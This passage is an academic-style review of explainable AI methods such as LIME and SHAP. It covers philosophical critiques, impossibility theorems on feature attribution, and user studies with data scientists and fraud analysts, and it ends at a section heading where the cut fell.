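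An explanation can likewise be reused in a context it wasn't made for. For example, a data scientist might use SHAP to decide which inputs to keep in a model, and the company might later put the same figures in letters to customers it refused. The highest-ranked input, though useful to the data scientist, may be useless to a customer because it is something she cannot change, such as her age.

Generality across models does matter here, because a package that runs on every model is easier to use in every setting, and a team that never has to adapt its tool has one fewer occasion to ask whether the tool suits the job. This is plausible, but Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on a handful of user studies and on the design of the packages, so how often this happens remains unclear.

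Their remedies largely keep the existing methods. They want people affected by decisions to help design explanations, and researchers to test explanations on people with real problems. They also recommend charts that are harder to misread. A chart might include a reminder that the bars for income and debt can't be read separately when the two inputs are closely related, or it might show several explanations side by side with their differences marked. If remedies like these work, the fault lies in how people present and use general methods.

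### Watson's objections to model-agnostic methods

Watson aims his criticism mainly at model-agnostic, post-hoc methods and makes three objections, which bear on context to different degrees.

He first argues that researchers demand faithful explanations without saying what the explanations should be faithful to. When Jack asks why he received the diagnosis, he may be asking about the model or about his body. Questions about the model are unusually easy to answer, because an analyst can lower Jack's heart rate in the input, hold everything else fixed and see directly whether the diagnosis changes, without worrying about hidden causes. Questions about Jack's body are much harder, because heart rate may only stand in for some unmeasured process, and a patient with a lower heart rate who is otherwise identical to Jack may be biologically impossible.

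Watson sorts out such cases using the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea that a question has no definite meaning until we fix its context, level of abstraction and purpose. For example, "Is there beer in the fridge?" may be about tonight's party or someone's general habits, and the person asking may want a drink or room for her groceries. If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, his question is about the model, and Watson considers LIME and SHAP appropriate. If Jill trusts the model and hopes to learn about the disease from it, she needs a measure that accounts for how the inputs vary together. This objection supports the second premise, but it also identifies a context in which LIME and SHAP are the right tools.

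The second objection is that popular methods do not report how often they are wrong. Watson wants explanations to pass severe tests, meaning tests that would probably have exposed an error if there were one. He reproduces an example in which a curved function is approximated by a straight line around one fixed point. The same input gets a positive, negative or zero weight depending only on the width of the region around that point, and a user who sees one of these weights cannot know about the others. The LIME package does report how well its simple model fits, but not how far from the case the explanation remains valid. Watson holds that explanations need such tests whatever the context, although the error rate people can tolerate varies. This objection is separate from the argument from context, because it would stand even if everybody asked the same question.

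Watson's last objection comes closest to that argument. He thinks an explanation should be an exchange between at least two parties, whereas current methods produce a fixed output. Tailoring that output to the listener would not be enough, because it may still confuse them or prompt a question nobody foresaw. If Jack learns that his heart rate mattered most, he may ask whether his medication lowered it, and then whether the model's inputs include the medication. Watson calls such a personalised exchange "simply impossible" with methods like LIME and SHAP.

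That is true of one run of SHAP, but not of a doctor who listens to Jack's next question and runs SHAP again with a different comparison. Watson himself lists exceptions. MUSE, a method for producing sets of rules, lets users name the inputs that interest them. Some methods for finding recourse, the changes that would get someone a different decision, accept the user's criteria for which changes are feasible. Sokol and Flach have built ways to question a black-box model interactively. Watson found few such methods and little use of them in practice, but they show that a method can treat the model as a black box and still respond to the person asking.

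### Settings that carry context

The most direct reply is that the analyst can choose the settings to suit the context. If c is the context and h is the analyst's rule for choosing settings, then s = h(c). The output is m(f, x, D, h(c)), which varies with the context even though c is not an input to m.

Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms* (2021), had already given an example. Bert and Ernie have identical medical records, and a model has assessed their risk of diabetes. Both want to reduce their risk, but Bert does not want to eat fewer carbohydrates and Ernie does not want to eat less fat. Watson writes down each man's preferences as a table of utilities, numbers for how much the man would value each outcome. The method then calculates Shapley values for each man over a different set of relevant cases, so the two men get different attributions from the same input.

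This is a counterexample to the claim that a general method cannot use context. The difficulty is in specifying h. Somebody has to find out what Bert wants and express it as numbers, and a patient who has just learned that he may develop diabetes may not know what he wants. Some settings are fairly easy to infer from what a person says. For example, someone who asks why she was refused rather than referred to a member of staff has more or less told the analyst which output to explain. Other settings, such as σ, the width of LIME's neighbourhood, have no obvious counterpart in anything a person would say.

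Mistakes in h are also hard to notice. If the analyst misunderstands the question, the software returns a set of contributions that answers a different one, in the same format as the right answer. A lender that chooses the settings for explaining its own refusals is also tempted to prefer those that make the refusals look reasonable.

### People and institutions that supply context

Another reply is that the output of a method is not itself the explanation. Nyrup and Robinson's definition of explainability includes an explainer as well as an audience. A doctor acting as the explainer can leave out some of the SHAP values, say what the rest mean for her patient, and add facts that the model never had. Two patients may then receive different explanations even though the software produced identical numbers. Nyrup and new co-authors revised this framework in 2026. In their abstract, which appears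 in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026), they describe explanation as a "goal-directed, situated activity".

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that organisations should do much of the explaining. What they call an institutional explanation gives medical professionals reasons to rely on a system in their own practice. It covers the designers' aims and values, how they worked with the system's intended users, and when the system will next be checked. Theunissen and Browning compare this with a consent form signed before surgery, which reassures a patient only because she already trusts the training, licensing and oversight of surgeons. They think that accuracy scores and charts of contributions likewise help a doctor only if she has grounds to trust the people behind the system.

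Theunissen and Browning's main example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, which looked absurd to doctors, who know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The model was right about the patients in its data, because hospitals had treated those with asthma faster and more intensively, so more of them survived. Theunissen and Browning argue that listing how much each input contributed to the prediction would not have cleared up the confusion. The list would have correctly ranked asthma as the strongest reason for the low risk, but no single input represented "aggressive treatment". The doctors needed to know that each prediction assumed the usual care for such a patient.

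The example shows convincingly what the doctors lacked, but the list of contributions still has a use. Somebody has to notice that the model treats asthma as protective before people who know how the hospital works can explain why, and a feature attribution is a good way to notice it.

Institutions also know things about a setting that nobody can learn from a model's outputs. Theunissen and Browning describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. In clinics, many images were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the system performed much worse on these or could not read them at all. Settings also change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted Epic's algorithm for predicting which patients would deteriorate, though nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning consider this defensible because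 doctors had little other guidance at the time. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, so the original reasons for relying on the algorithm no longer held.

*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* reports on a 2026 framework for radiology that divides the work in a similar way, among developers, vendors and healthcare institutions. The framework requires explanations to suit both the user and the clinical task.

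The information an institution can supply has limits. A doctor may know that a hospital tested a system carefully without knowing whether it has gone wrong for her patient. A company that explains why people should trust its product also stands to gain from that trust, and regular audits reduce this conflict of interest only if the auditors are independent. Someone also has to pass the information on. Theunissen and Browning mention a cancer patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because an algorithm predicted that it would help. They could not tell her how its makers had trained it, which cancers it was most reliable on or when anyone had last evaluated it.

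### Simplified explanations as idealised models

A separate dispute concerns whether post-hoc explanations explain at all. LIME's weighted sum works differently from the model it approximates, and their outputs sometimes differ. Some critics conclude that such explanations are rationalisations that give people a false sense of understanding.

The natural defence is that many useful scientific models are false in places. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Physicists have a more accurate equation, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Yao makes a similar point about Newtonian physics, which teachers introduce before relativity although it is less accurate. Yao concludes that we can judge separately whether an explanation is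 accurate and whether it produces understanding.

LIME's simplifications can help in the same ways. A weighted sum is short enough to read, and the reader can ignore any input with a weight of zero. LIME also concentrates on cases close to the applicant's own, which shows the effects of small changes, the ones she is most likely to be able to make. This defence refutes the claim that a simplified copy of a model can never explain it.

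This defence does not answer the argument about context, and in one respect it strengthens that argument. Whether a simplification is good depends on what the reader wants to do. Ignoring distant cases suits an applicant who might raise her income slightly, but not an auditor who wants to know how the model treats people quite unlike that applicant. The defence therefore assumes that someone has already matched the simplification to the purpose.

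The audience also has to know that the explanation is a simplification. A physicist who uses the gas law knows that real molecules attract one another and roughly when this starts to matter, but a person who sees a zero in a LIME explanation may take it literally. The contract, for example, gives its due date in two clauses, each with a weight near zero. An editor who took those weights literally might cut both clauses and leave the contract without a due date.

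### Finding out the context and using it

The argument supports the claim that a general method cannot identify the context on its own, but not the stronger claim that it cannot use context, since Bert and Ernie get different attributions once someone has written down what they want.

Settings still can't account for every difference in context. Suppose two hospitals use the same pneumonia model. The first sends every patient with asthma straight to intensive care. The second uses the model's risk score to decide who needs intensive care. In the first hospital, a low score for a patient with asthma is a reasonable forecast because she will receive intensive care. In the second, the same score could keep her from receiving it. The function f is identical in both hospitals, so the same queries return the same answers, and a method that relies on them can't distinguish the hospitals, whatever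 its settings. It also can't distinguish two identical models when only one has been carefully tested.

Methods that look inside the model do no better here, because identical models also have the same internals. The missing facts are about how each hospital treats asthma, and someone who knows them has to supply them, either as data the method can use or as part of what she tells the doctors.

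## Theorems on whether one explanation can serve every purpose

The driver and the crash investigator need different explanations, but a single example cannot show how common such cases are. Several theorems address the general question of how much people with different questions about a model can learn from one summary of its outputs. They do not cover facts that cannot be learned by querying the model, such as how a hospital treats asthma.

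### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each fits a simple model g to a complex model f around a case x₀. They call this local function approximation and write it as

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ drawn from Z.

G is the family of simple models, as in LIME. ξ is a random disturbance that combines with x₀ to give an altered case. The neighbourhood Z is the probability distribution of ξ, so it determines on which altered cases g has to match f and how much each one counts. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f on an altered case. Its average must be zero exactly when g matches f throughout the neighbourhood.

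In all eight methods g is a weighted sum. They differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss:

| Method | Altered cases | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs switched off at random, near-copies counting most | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Inputs switched off at random, weighted by the Shapley formula | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One input switched off at a time | Changes in output |
| C-LIME | Random amounts added to the inputs | Outputs |
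| SmoothGrad | Random amounts added to the inputs | Slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | The same, with the amounts shrinking to zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All inputs multiplied by one random fraction | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | The same, with the fraction approaching 1 | Slopes |

A slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. Software usually computes it from the model's internals, so the last four methods are model-agnostic only if the analyst estimates the slopes by querying the model.

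The framework shows why the rival lender's two explanations differ. LIME with a very small σ gave about −4 for income and −12 for years in the job, while SHAP gave −7 and −15. Each method fitted a different set of altered cases, so neither pair is a mistake.

### Why no approximation is best everywhere

An explanation that was accurate in every neighbourhood would remove the need to choose one. Han and colleagues prove that for most models there isn't one. Let d(f, G) be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the simple model whose worst error is smallest:

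d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the loss between f and g at x).

By their "no free lunch" theorem, if g* has a loss of at most ε throughout a neighbourhood Z₁, there is always another neighbourhood Z₂ in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

To prove this, let Z₂ be the straight line from x₀ to the input where g* is furthest from f. The largest loss of g* on this line is then its largest loss anywhere, which is at least d(f, G), as it is for every g in G.

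Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone. The score is x², where x is income in tens of thousands and runs from 0 to 10, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant who earns 40,000 scores 16. Let G be the set of straight lines, and let the loss be the plain difference between the line and the score.

The line 8x − 16 touches the curve at x = 4, and its error at any other income is (x − 4)². For incomes between 30,000 and 50,000, the error is at most 1 point. The line works well for the applicant because at 45,000 it gives her a score of exactly 20, and her true score would be 20.25. At 100,000 it gives 64, but the true score is 100.

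The best single line for the whole range is 10x − 12.5. It is never off by more than 12.5 points, so d(f, G) is 12.5. An auditor who wants a rough summary of the lender's policy might well prefer it. But it gives the applicant a score of 27.5, which suggests the lender should have approved her.

How much the theorem matters depends on d(f, G). If the model is a weighted sum, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. The theorem also guarantees only that the explanation fits badly somewhere, and for a very jagged model there may be no line that fits better there. Most importantly, the theorem applies to one fixed g*, but an analyst can fit a new one for each question. Han and colleagues hold that once someone has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the g* for that neighbourhood. They call the result of specifying all the parts "an explanation method tailored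 to a given context".

They also propose a test for choosing between methods, which is that a method should return f when f belongs to G. Take the first lender's formula, 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years in job. Vanilla Gradients passes because it returns the weights 0.5, −1 and 2. In their setting, where switching an input off means setting it to zero, LIME and Kernel SHAP fail because they return each weight times the applicant's own value, which gives 20, −15 and 4. But the test favours one purpose. An applicant who wants to know how much an extra thousand in income would add to the score needs the 0.5, while someone checking how the lender arrived at a score of 9 is better off with 20, −15 and 4, which add up to it.

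Han and colleagues found the same problem when they compared the methods experimentally. They trained neural networks to predict countries' life expectancy, explained 100 predictions with each method, and changed the inputs that the method had ranked least important. If a method ranks inputs well, these changes should barely affect the prediction. Which methods did best depended largely on how the researchers changed the inputs. When they set the inputs to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random amounts instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

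### Local questions that SHAP values leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that explanations from an important group of methods are not always reliable, even close to the case they explain. This goes further than Han and colleagues' theorem, which is compatible with every explanation being reliable close to its own case.

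Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the comparison data. This is Lundberg and Lee's local accuracy, with that average as the base value. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, it gives each input the contribution it would get from its own function alone. The model itself need not be linear. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the theorems do not cover LIME or Vanilla Gradients.

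Bilodeau and colleagues consider what happens to a model's output when one input changes by up to δ. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her score. A hospital may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays responds to a watermark in the corner, which it should ignore.

They treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides by any rule she likes. The rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets a specificity equal to 1 − sensitivity. The main theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear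 attribution can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A model with one input shows why. Suppose the only comparison case is a person earning 60,000. Completeness then forces the applicant's attribution to be her score minus that person's score. Here are three possible models, each running in straight lines between the incomes shown:

| Model | Score at 35,000 | At 40,000 (applicant) | At 45,000 | At 60,000 | Attribution |
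|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 16 | 20 | 30 | −14 |
| B | 20 | 16 | 12 | 30 | −14 |
| C | 12 | 16 | 20 | 2 | +14 |

A small raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts her under model B, but the attribution is the same. Models A and C give her the same output at every income from 35,000 to 45,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any number φ, some model has both that behaviour and an attribution of φ. To construct one, you keep the model fixed near the applicant and change it further away, where the comparison cases are, until the average yields an attribution of φ.

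The proof requires some comparison cases outside the range of changes that interests the user. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to join any local behaviour to straight pieces elsewhere, such as neural networks of reasonable size. The result can fail for less flexible models. For example, if the applicant knows that the first lender uses a weighted sum, she can divide her −10 for income by the 20,000 difference between her income and the average applicant's to recover the true weight of half a point per thousand.

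The worst case may be rare, since nobody picks a lender's model to confuse SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies to this objection. One is a calculation for simple curves such as ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. They find that the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve there more than a quarter of the time. This result depends on the comparison data more than they state. It holds if the data average zero and their squares average between a half and one. But a single comparison case at 0.8 also meets their stated condition, and then the two disagree only about 2% of the time.

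Their experiments are a better reply. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test, both at finding the direction that would raise the output and at detecting whether the output responded. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds random amounts to the inputs did much better on some tabular datasets and no better on others. Every method was close to guessing on images, but those results carry less weight because each input was a single pixel, and few people need to know what one pixel does.

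Bilodeau and colleagues cite a real case of such an inference. In a 2021 study of the eligibility rules for cancer trials, Liu and co-authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measure of survival. If model A in the table above had a score of 16 at 60,000, income would get an attribution of zero, even though the score would still rise with income around 40,000.

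### Querying for a particular task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task, then querying the model for exactly the information the task requires. The applicant can resubmit her application with an income of 45,000. Model A returns 20 and model B returns 12. This one query provides information that the SHAP attribution could not, because in this example SHAP uses only the scores at 40,000 and 60,000.

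Checking whether a model ignores an input takes more queries, but often not many. Suppose the output can never change faster than the input does, and the analyst wants to know whether moving the input by up to 5% can change the output by 1% or more. If it can, the output must differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, because a 1% change in output requires at least a 1% change in input. Each query at a random point in the range then has at least a one in five chance of detecting the change, and a dozen queries detect it more than 90% of the time. If the model does ignore the input, no query will detect a change. The impossibility theorem still applies to SHAP under this limit on how fast the output can change.

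This procedure needs only inputs and outputs, so it is as model-agnostic as SHAP. The theorem therefore counts against computing an attribution before deciding how to use it, but not against general methods. To run the procedure, the analyst must know which input matters, how much it could realistically change, and how large a change in the output is worth detecting. These are facts about the person asking. For example, an applicant may hope for a raise of 5,000 but not of 60,000.

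Even a precise question about a model can take many queries to answer. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate it at roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. They regard finding methods that are both efficient and provably reliable as an open problem.

### When an explanation is informative

Direct querying suits people who already know what they want to ask. An auditor often hopes that explanations of a few decisions will reveal something about the rest of the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines when a single explanation can do this.

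They start from F, the set of all models that the reader considers possible. Seeing the output for a case x₀ rules out the models that would have returned something else, which leaves a smaller set, F_predict. Seeing the explanation also rules out the models that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if

R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict).

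R_n, the Rademacher complexity, measures how flexible a set of functions is. Each of n randomly drawn cases is labelled +1 or −1 by a coin toss, and the function that fits these labels best is the one with the highest average of label times output. R_n is this highest average, averaged over many draws. A flexible set can fit almost any labels, while a set with one function scores zero on average. An informative explanation therefore restricts what the model could be doing on other cases.

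This requirement is stricter than fidelity, because an "explanation" that repeated the model's output would be perfectly faithful but would rule out nothing. It is also stricter than requiring an explanation to rule something out. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient at x₀ rules out trees that jump exactly there, but the remaining trees are just as flexible as before.

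Günther and colleagues apply the definition to four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "income over 50,000 and at least four years in the job", together with the share of matching cases that get the same decision. A counterfactual is an altered case that gets a different decision.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
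|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions whose slopes are limited and change slowly; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of such trees, one per input | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
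| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious because SHAP uses cases from all over the data. Apart from the overall average, it uses only cases that share at least one exact value with the applicant, such as her income of 40,000. A tree of unlimited depth can make any predictions for other cases, whatever it predicts for these. Even when a model adds up a separate tree for each input and SHAP measures each tree's contribution correctly, the figure for an income of 40,000 may be no guide to the figure for 41,000. A tree of limited depth has too few branches for its predictions to vary so freely.

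One remedy is to know that the model is simple, but some kinds of simplicity don't help. If a model is nearly a straight line but has tiny, steep ripples, its gradient at any point reflects only the ripples. The other remedy is an explanation that covers a whole region. A gradient can come with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same decision for every case that matches its rule. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that every case closer to the applicant than the counterfactual is gets the applicant's decision.

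These guarantees are hard to obtain from queries alone. A thousand matching cases may all get the same decision even though an untested matching case would get a different one, and practical software for counterfactuals looks for a close case without proving that it is the closest. Someone who knows the model's structure may therefore have to supply the guarantee. Computing one can also be slow. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) finds that explanations with guarantees can be efficient to compute for a model as a whole but remain hard to compute for single decisions, which are what applicants usually want explained.

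Günther and colleagues conclude that it is hard to imagine current local methods being suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the EU's AI Act. This is a serious warning for auditors who reason from one decision to others. They need either some assurance about the model or a different kind of explanation. However, the measure is all or nothing, and Günther and colleagues have yet to work out how much information an explanation needs to contain to be useful in practice. Some accurate image classifiers have gradients that change slowly, so the favourable conditions need not exclude every useful model.

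The conclusion has less force for the applicant. Suppose the rival lender tells her that it would have approved her if she had been in her job for five years, on her present income. If the lender's model could be any continuous function, this explanation is not informative in the formal sense, because it determines the decision at only one point. But she has already been in the job for two years, and she may be at that point in three more. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only concern one decision, and reply that nobody can judge an explanation algorithm by looking at its explanations in isolation. That is a good reason to study algorithms their way, but the applicant has still learned what she asked, provided the lender keeps the same model.

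### Retrained models and claims about the world

The theorems so far concern one trained model, but lenders retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as annual income and monthly pay. Two equally accurate models may differ in which of these inputs they rely on. A ranking of inputs is faithful if it matches the model, stable if it is the same for equally good models, and complete if it leaves no pair unranked. This completeness is unrelated to the property Bilodeau and colleagues call by that name. No ranking can be all three, because faithfulness requires income first for one model and pay first for the other, while stability requires the same order for both. A ranking can avoid the conflict by leaving the pair tied, which gives up completeness, or by changing with the model, which gives up stability. The proof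 has passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step but not whether the assumptions fit a real lender.

Which property to give up depends on the task. A developer repairing the current model needs a ranking of inputs that matches it, even if the ranking changes in next month's version. A regulator comparing a lender's practice over several years may prefer a ranking that leaves income and pay tied.

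*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) considers people who use a model to learn about the world. It focuses on suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model correct another input. For example, a blood test may read too high on some days because the machine drifts. If the hospital records the drift, a model can subtract it from the reading, although the drift has nothing to do with who is ill. According to the paper, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to such variables. This is correct for an engineer who wants to know what the model uses, but it would mislead a doctor looking for signs of the disease.

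Jill, the doctor in Watson's example, hopes to learn about a rare disease from a diagnostic model. She faces this difficulty even if the model is accurate and the explanation is faithful. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) points out that accuracy compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model works the way the disease does. Jill can use the explanation to decide which hypotheses to investigate, but she needs evidence from outside the model to confirm them.

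## What happens when general methods are tested in real tasks

The theorems describe what someone could infer from an explanation if she read it perfectly. Finding out whether an explanation helps a fraud analyst or a doctor work better requires testing people. Many researchers do this with a substitute for the real job, such as asking volunteers to guess the model's output. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Buçinca and co-authors in which success at such guessing did not predict whether explanations helped people with a real task.

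Tests on real tasks are rarer, and their results are mostly disappointing. An explanation may fail to help because it does not match the model (low fidelity), because it matches the model but lacks the information the task requires, or because it contains the right information but users misread it. These problems have different remedies, so it matters which one a study has found.

### Data scientists and planted errors

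*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) was an influential early test with practitioners and is part of the user research that Hancox-Li and Kumar rely on. Kaur and colleagues asked six data scientists what commonly goes wrong in their work, then planted such problems in US census records from 1994 and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at exactly 38.

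Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Five used SHAP's charts, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but the participants still found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed the trouble with age, and one saw that the data listed federal employees under three different names. Even so, they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the GAM saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Being able to read a model directly therefore does not prevent the mistake.

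Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model, but did not significantly reduce their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model above neutral for deployment. SHAP users answered fewer factual questions about their charts correctly than GAM users did, and found the work more demanding.

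Everyone in the study had either SHAP or a GAM, so the study cannot show whether people with neither would have found fewer problems. Explanations also have uses other than finding errors. Hancox-Li and Kumar contrast this study with another in which SHAP's explanations fitted human intuition well. Both findings can be true, and an explanation that feels natural may even make it harder to notice that something is odd.

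### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to compare how people perform with it and with the model's output alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Lundberg and co-authors, in which five anaesthesiologists used records of past operations to judge which patients risked running short of oxygen. They did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But nobody tested them with the model's predictions and no explanations, so the predictions may account for the whole improvement.

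*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) compared fraud reviews with and without explanations at an online retailer. The retailer's model scores each order for fraud risk. The system approves low-risk orders, rejects high-risk ones, and sends those in between to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 200 orders with only the order details, then 200 with the model's score as well, then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation added. Each explanation listed the six inputs, out of 111, that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

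The explanations came from LIME, TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP use the structure of the trees, so only LIME is strictly model-agnostic, but TreeSHAP produces the same kind of attribution as the general versions of SHAP.

Half the orders in the sample were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, 51% with the score added, and between 57% and 60% with both the score and explanations. The improvement from adding explanations to the score was not statistically significant, although Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. Jesus and colleagues had chosen their sample sizes to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

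Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, on orders that each had not seen before. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also increased the sample to 500 orders per condition and added two placebo explanations. One was made of randomly chosen inputs, and the other listed inputs that should not matter, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

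The researchers' main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, because of charges, penalties and the further fraud it attracts. Rejecting an honest $100 order costs only $80 on average, since many customers pay another way and most come back. Approving the honest order is worth $400, including the customer's future purchases.

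The table shows the results of both experiments. The third column gives the 2021 accuracy recalculated for a fraud rate of 15%, assuming the analysts would have caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of legitimate orders.

| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 accuracy at 15% fraud | 2022 accuracy | 2022 revenue lost | 2022 seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
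| Order details | 62.0% | 77% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the second experiment, the score made analysts more accurate and faster. Much of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each of which counts as ten extra minutes. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and both TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts. Random inputs did about as well as real explanations.

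### Which changes altered the conclusion

The two experiments differ mainly in the effect of the score. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in the follow-up. Neither experiment found a significant benefit from adding explanations to the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so they could not isolate the effect of each change, but some of the effects can be separated using their figures and those of Jesus and colleagues.

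The fraud rate alone changes whether analysts are more accurate with explanations or with only the order details. In 2021, analysts with TreeSHAP caught 31% of frauds and approved 88% of honest orders. With only the details, they caught 36% and approved 84%. For the same decisions, accuracy is higher with only the details when half the orders are fraudulent. At a fraud rate of 15%, it is higher with TreeSHAP, at 79% (0.15 × 0.31 + 0.85 × 0.88) compared with 77%.

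By the same calculation, the 2021 analysts would still have been less accurate with the score than with the details alone. In the second experiment, analysts made better decisions with the score, catching 49% of frauds instead of 25% and wrongly rejecting 12% of honest orders instead of 20%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the orders are fraudulent. Chance may also have contributed, as may practice, since both experiments showed the details first and added the score later. Escalation is a less likely cause, because the researchers counted escalated orders as correct and analysts escalated 6% of orders with the details alone but only 2% with the score, so this rule favoured the details.

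The same decisions can compare differently on accuracy and revenue. In the second experiment, the score significantly improved accuracy but not revenue, because the mistakes analysts avoided were mostly rejections of honest orders, which are cheaper than approvals of fraudulent ones. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest revenue loss of any condition, although its loss was not significantly different from that of the score alone. An analyst who approved every order would have been 85% accurate, better than every condition in the table, but would have lost the retailer about 13% of its possible revenue if fraudulent and honest orders were the same size on average.

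The placebos, which listed random inputs, tested whether any benefit came from the content of the explanations or from the extra list making analysts more careful. Analysts did as well with the placebos as with real explanations, so the content apparently added little. The order of the conditions weakens this comparison, because TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore the list.

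A finding about these methods therefore did not hold across two versions of the same job, even though the analysts, retailer and methods were the same. Another retailer, with a different fraud rate or different costs, would have even less reason to rely on it. The second experiment had only three analysts, who spent a short time with each condition and received no feedback on their decisions, so it does not prove that explanations are useless in fraud review. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods for specific uses, but they did not test such a method, or one that lets users adjust an explanation or question it in conversation.

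They also found that the analysts' opinions were a poor guide to performance. Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, yet they did not escalate significantly fewer orders with LIME. In the first experiment, the same analysts rated LIME worse than the other two methods at helping them decide faster.

### Experts and novices in 2026

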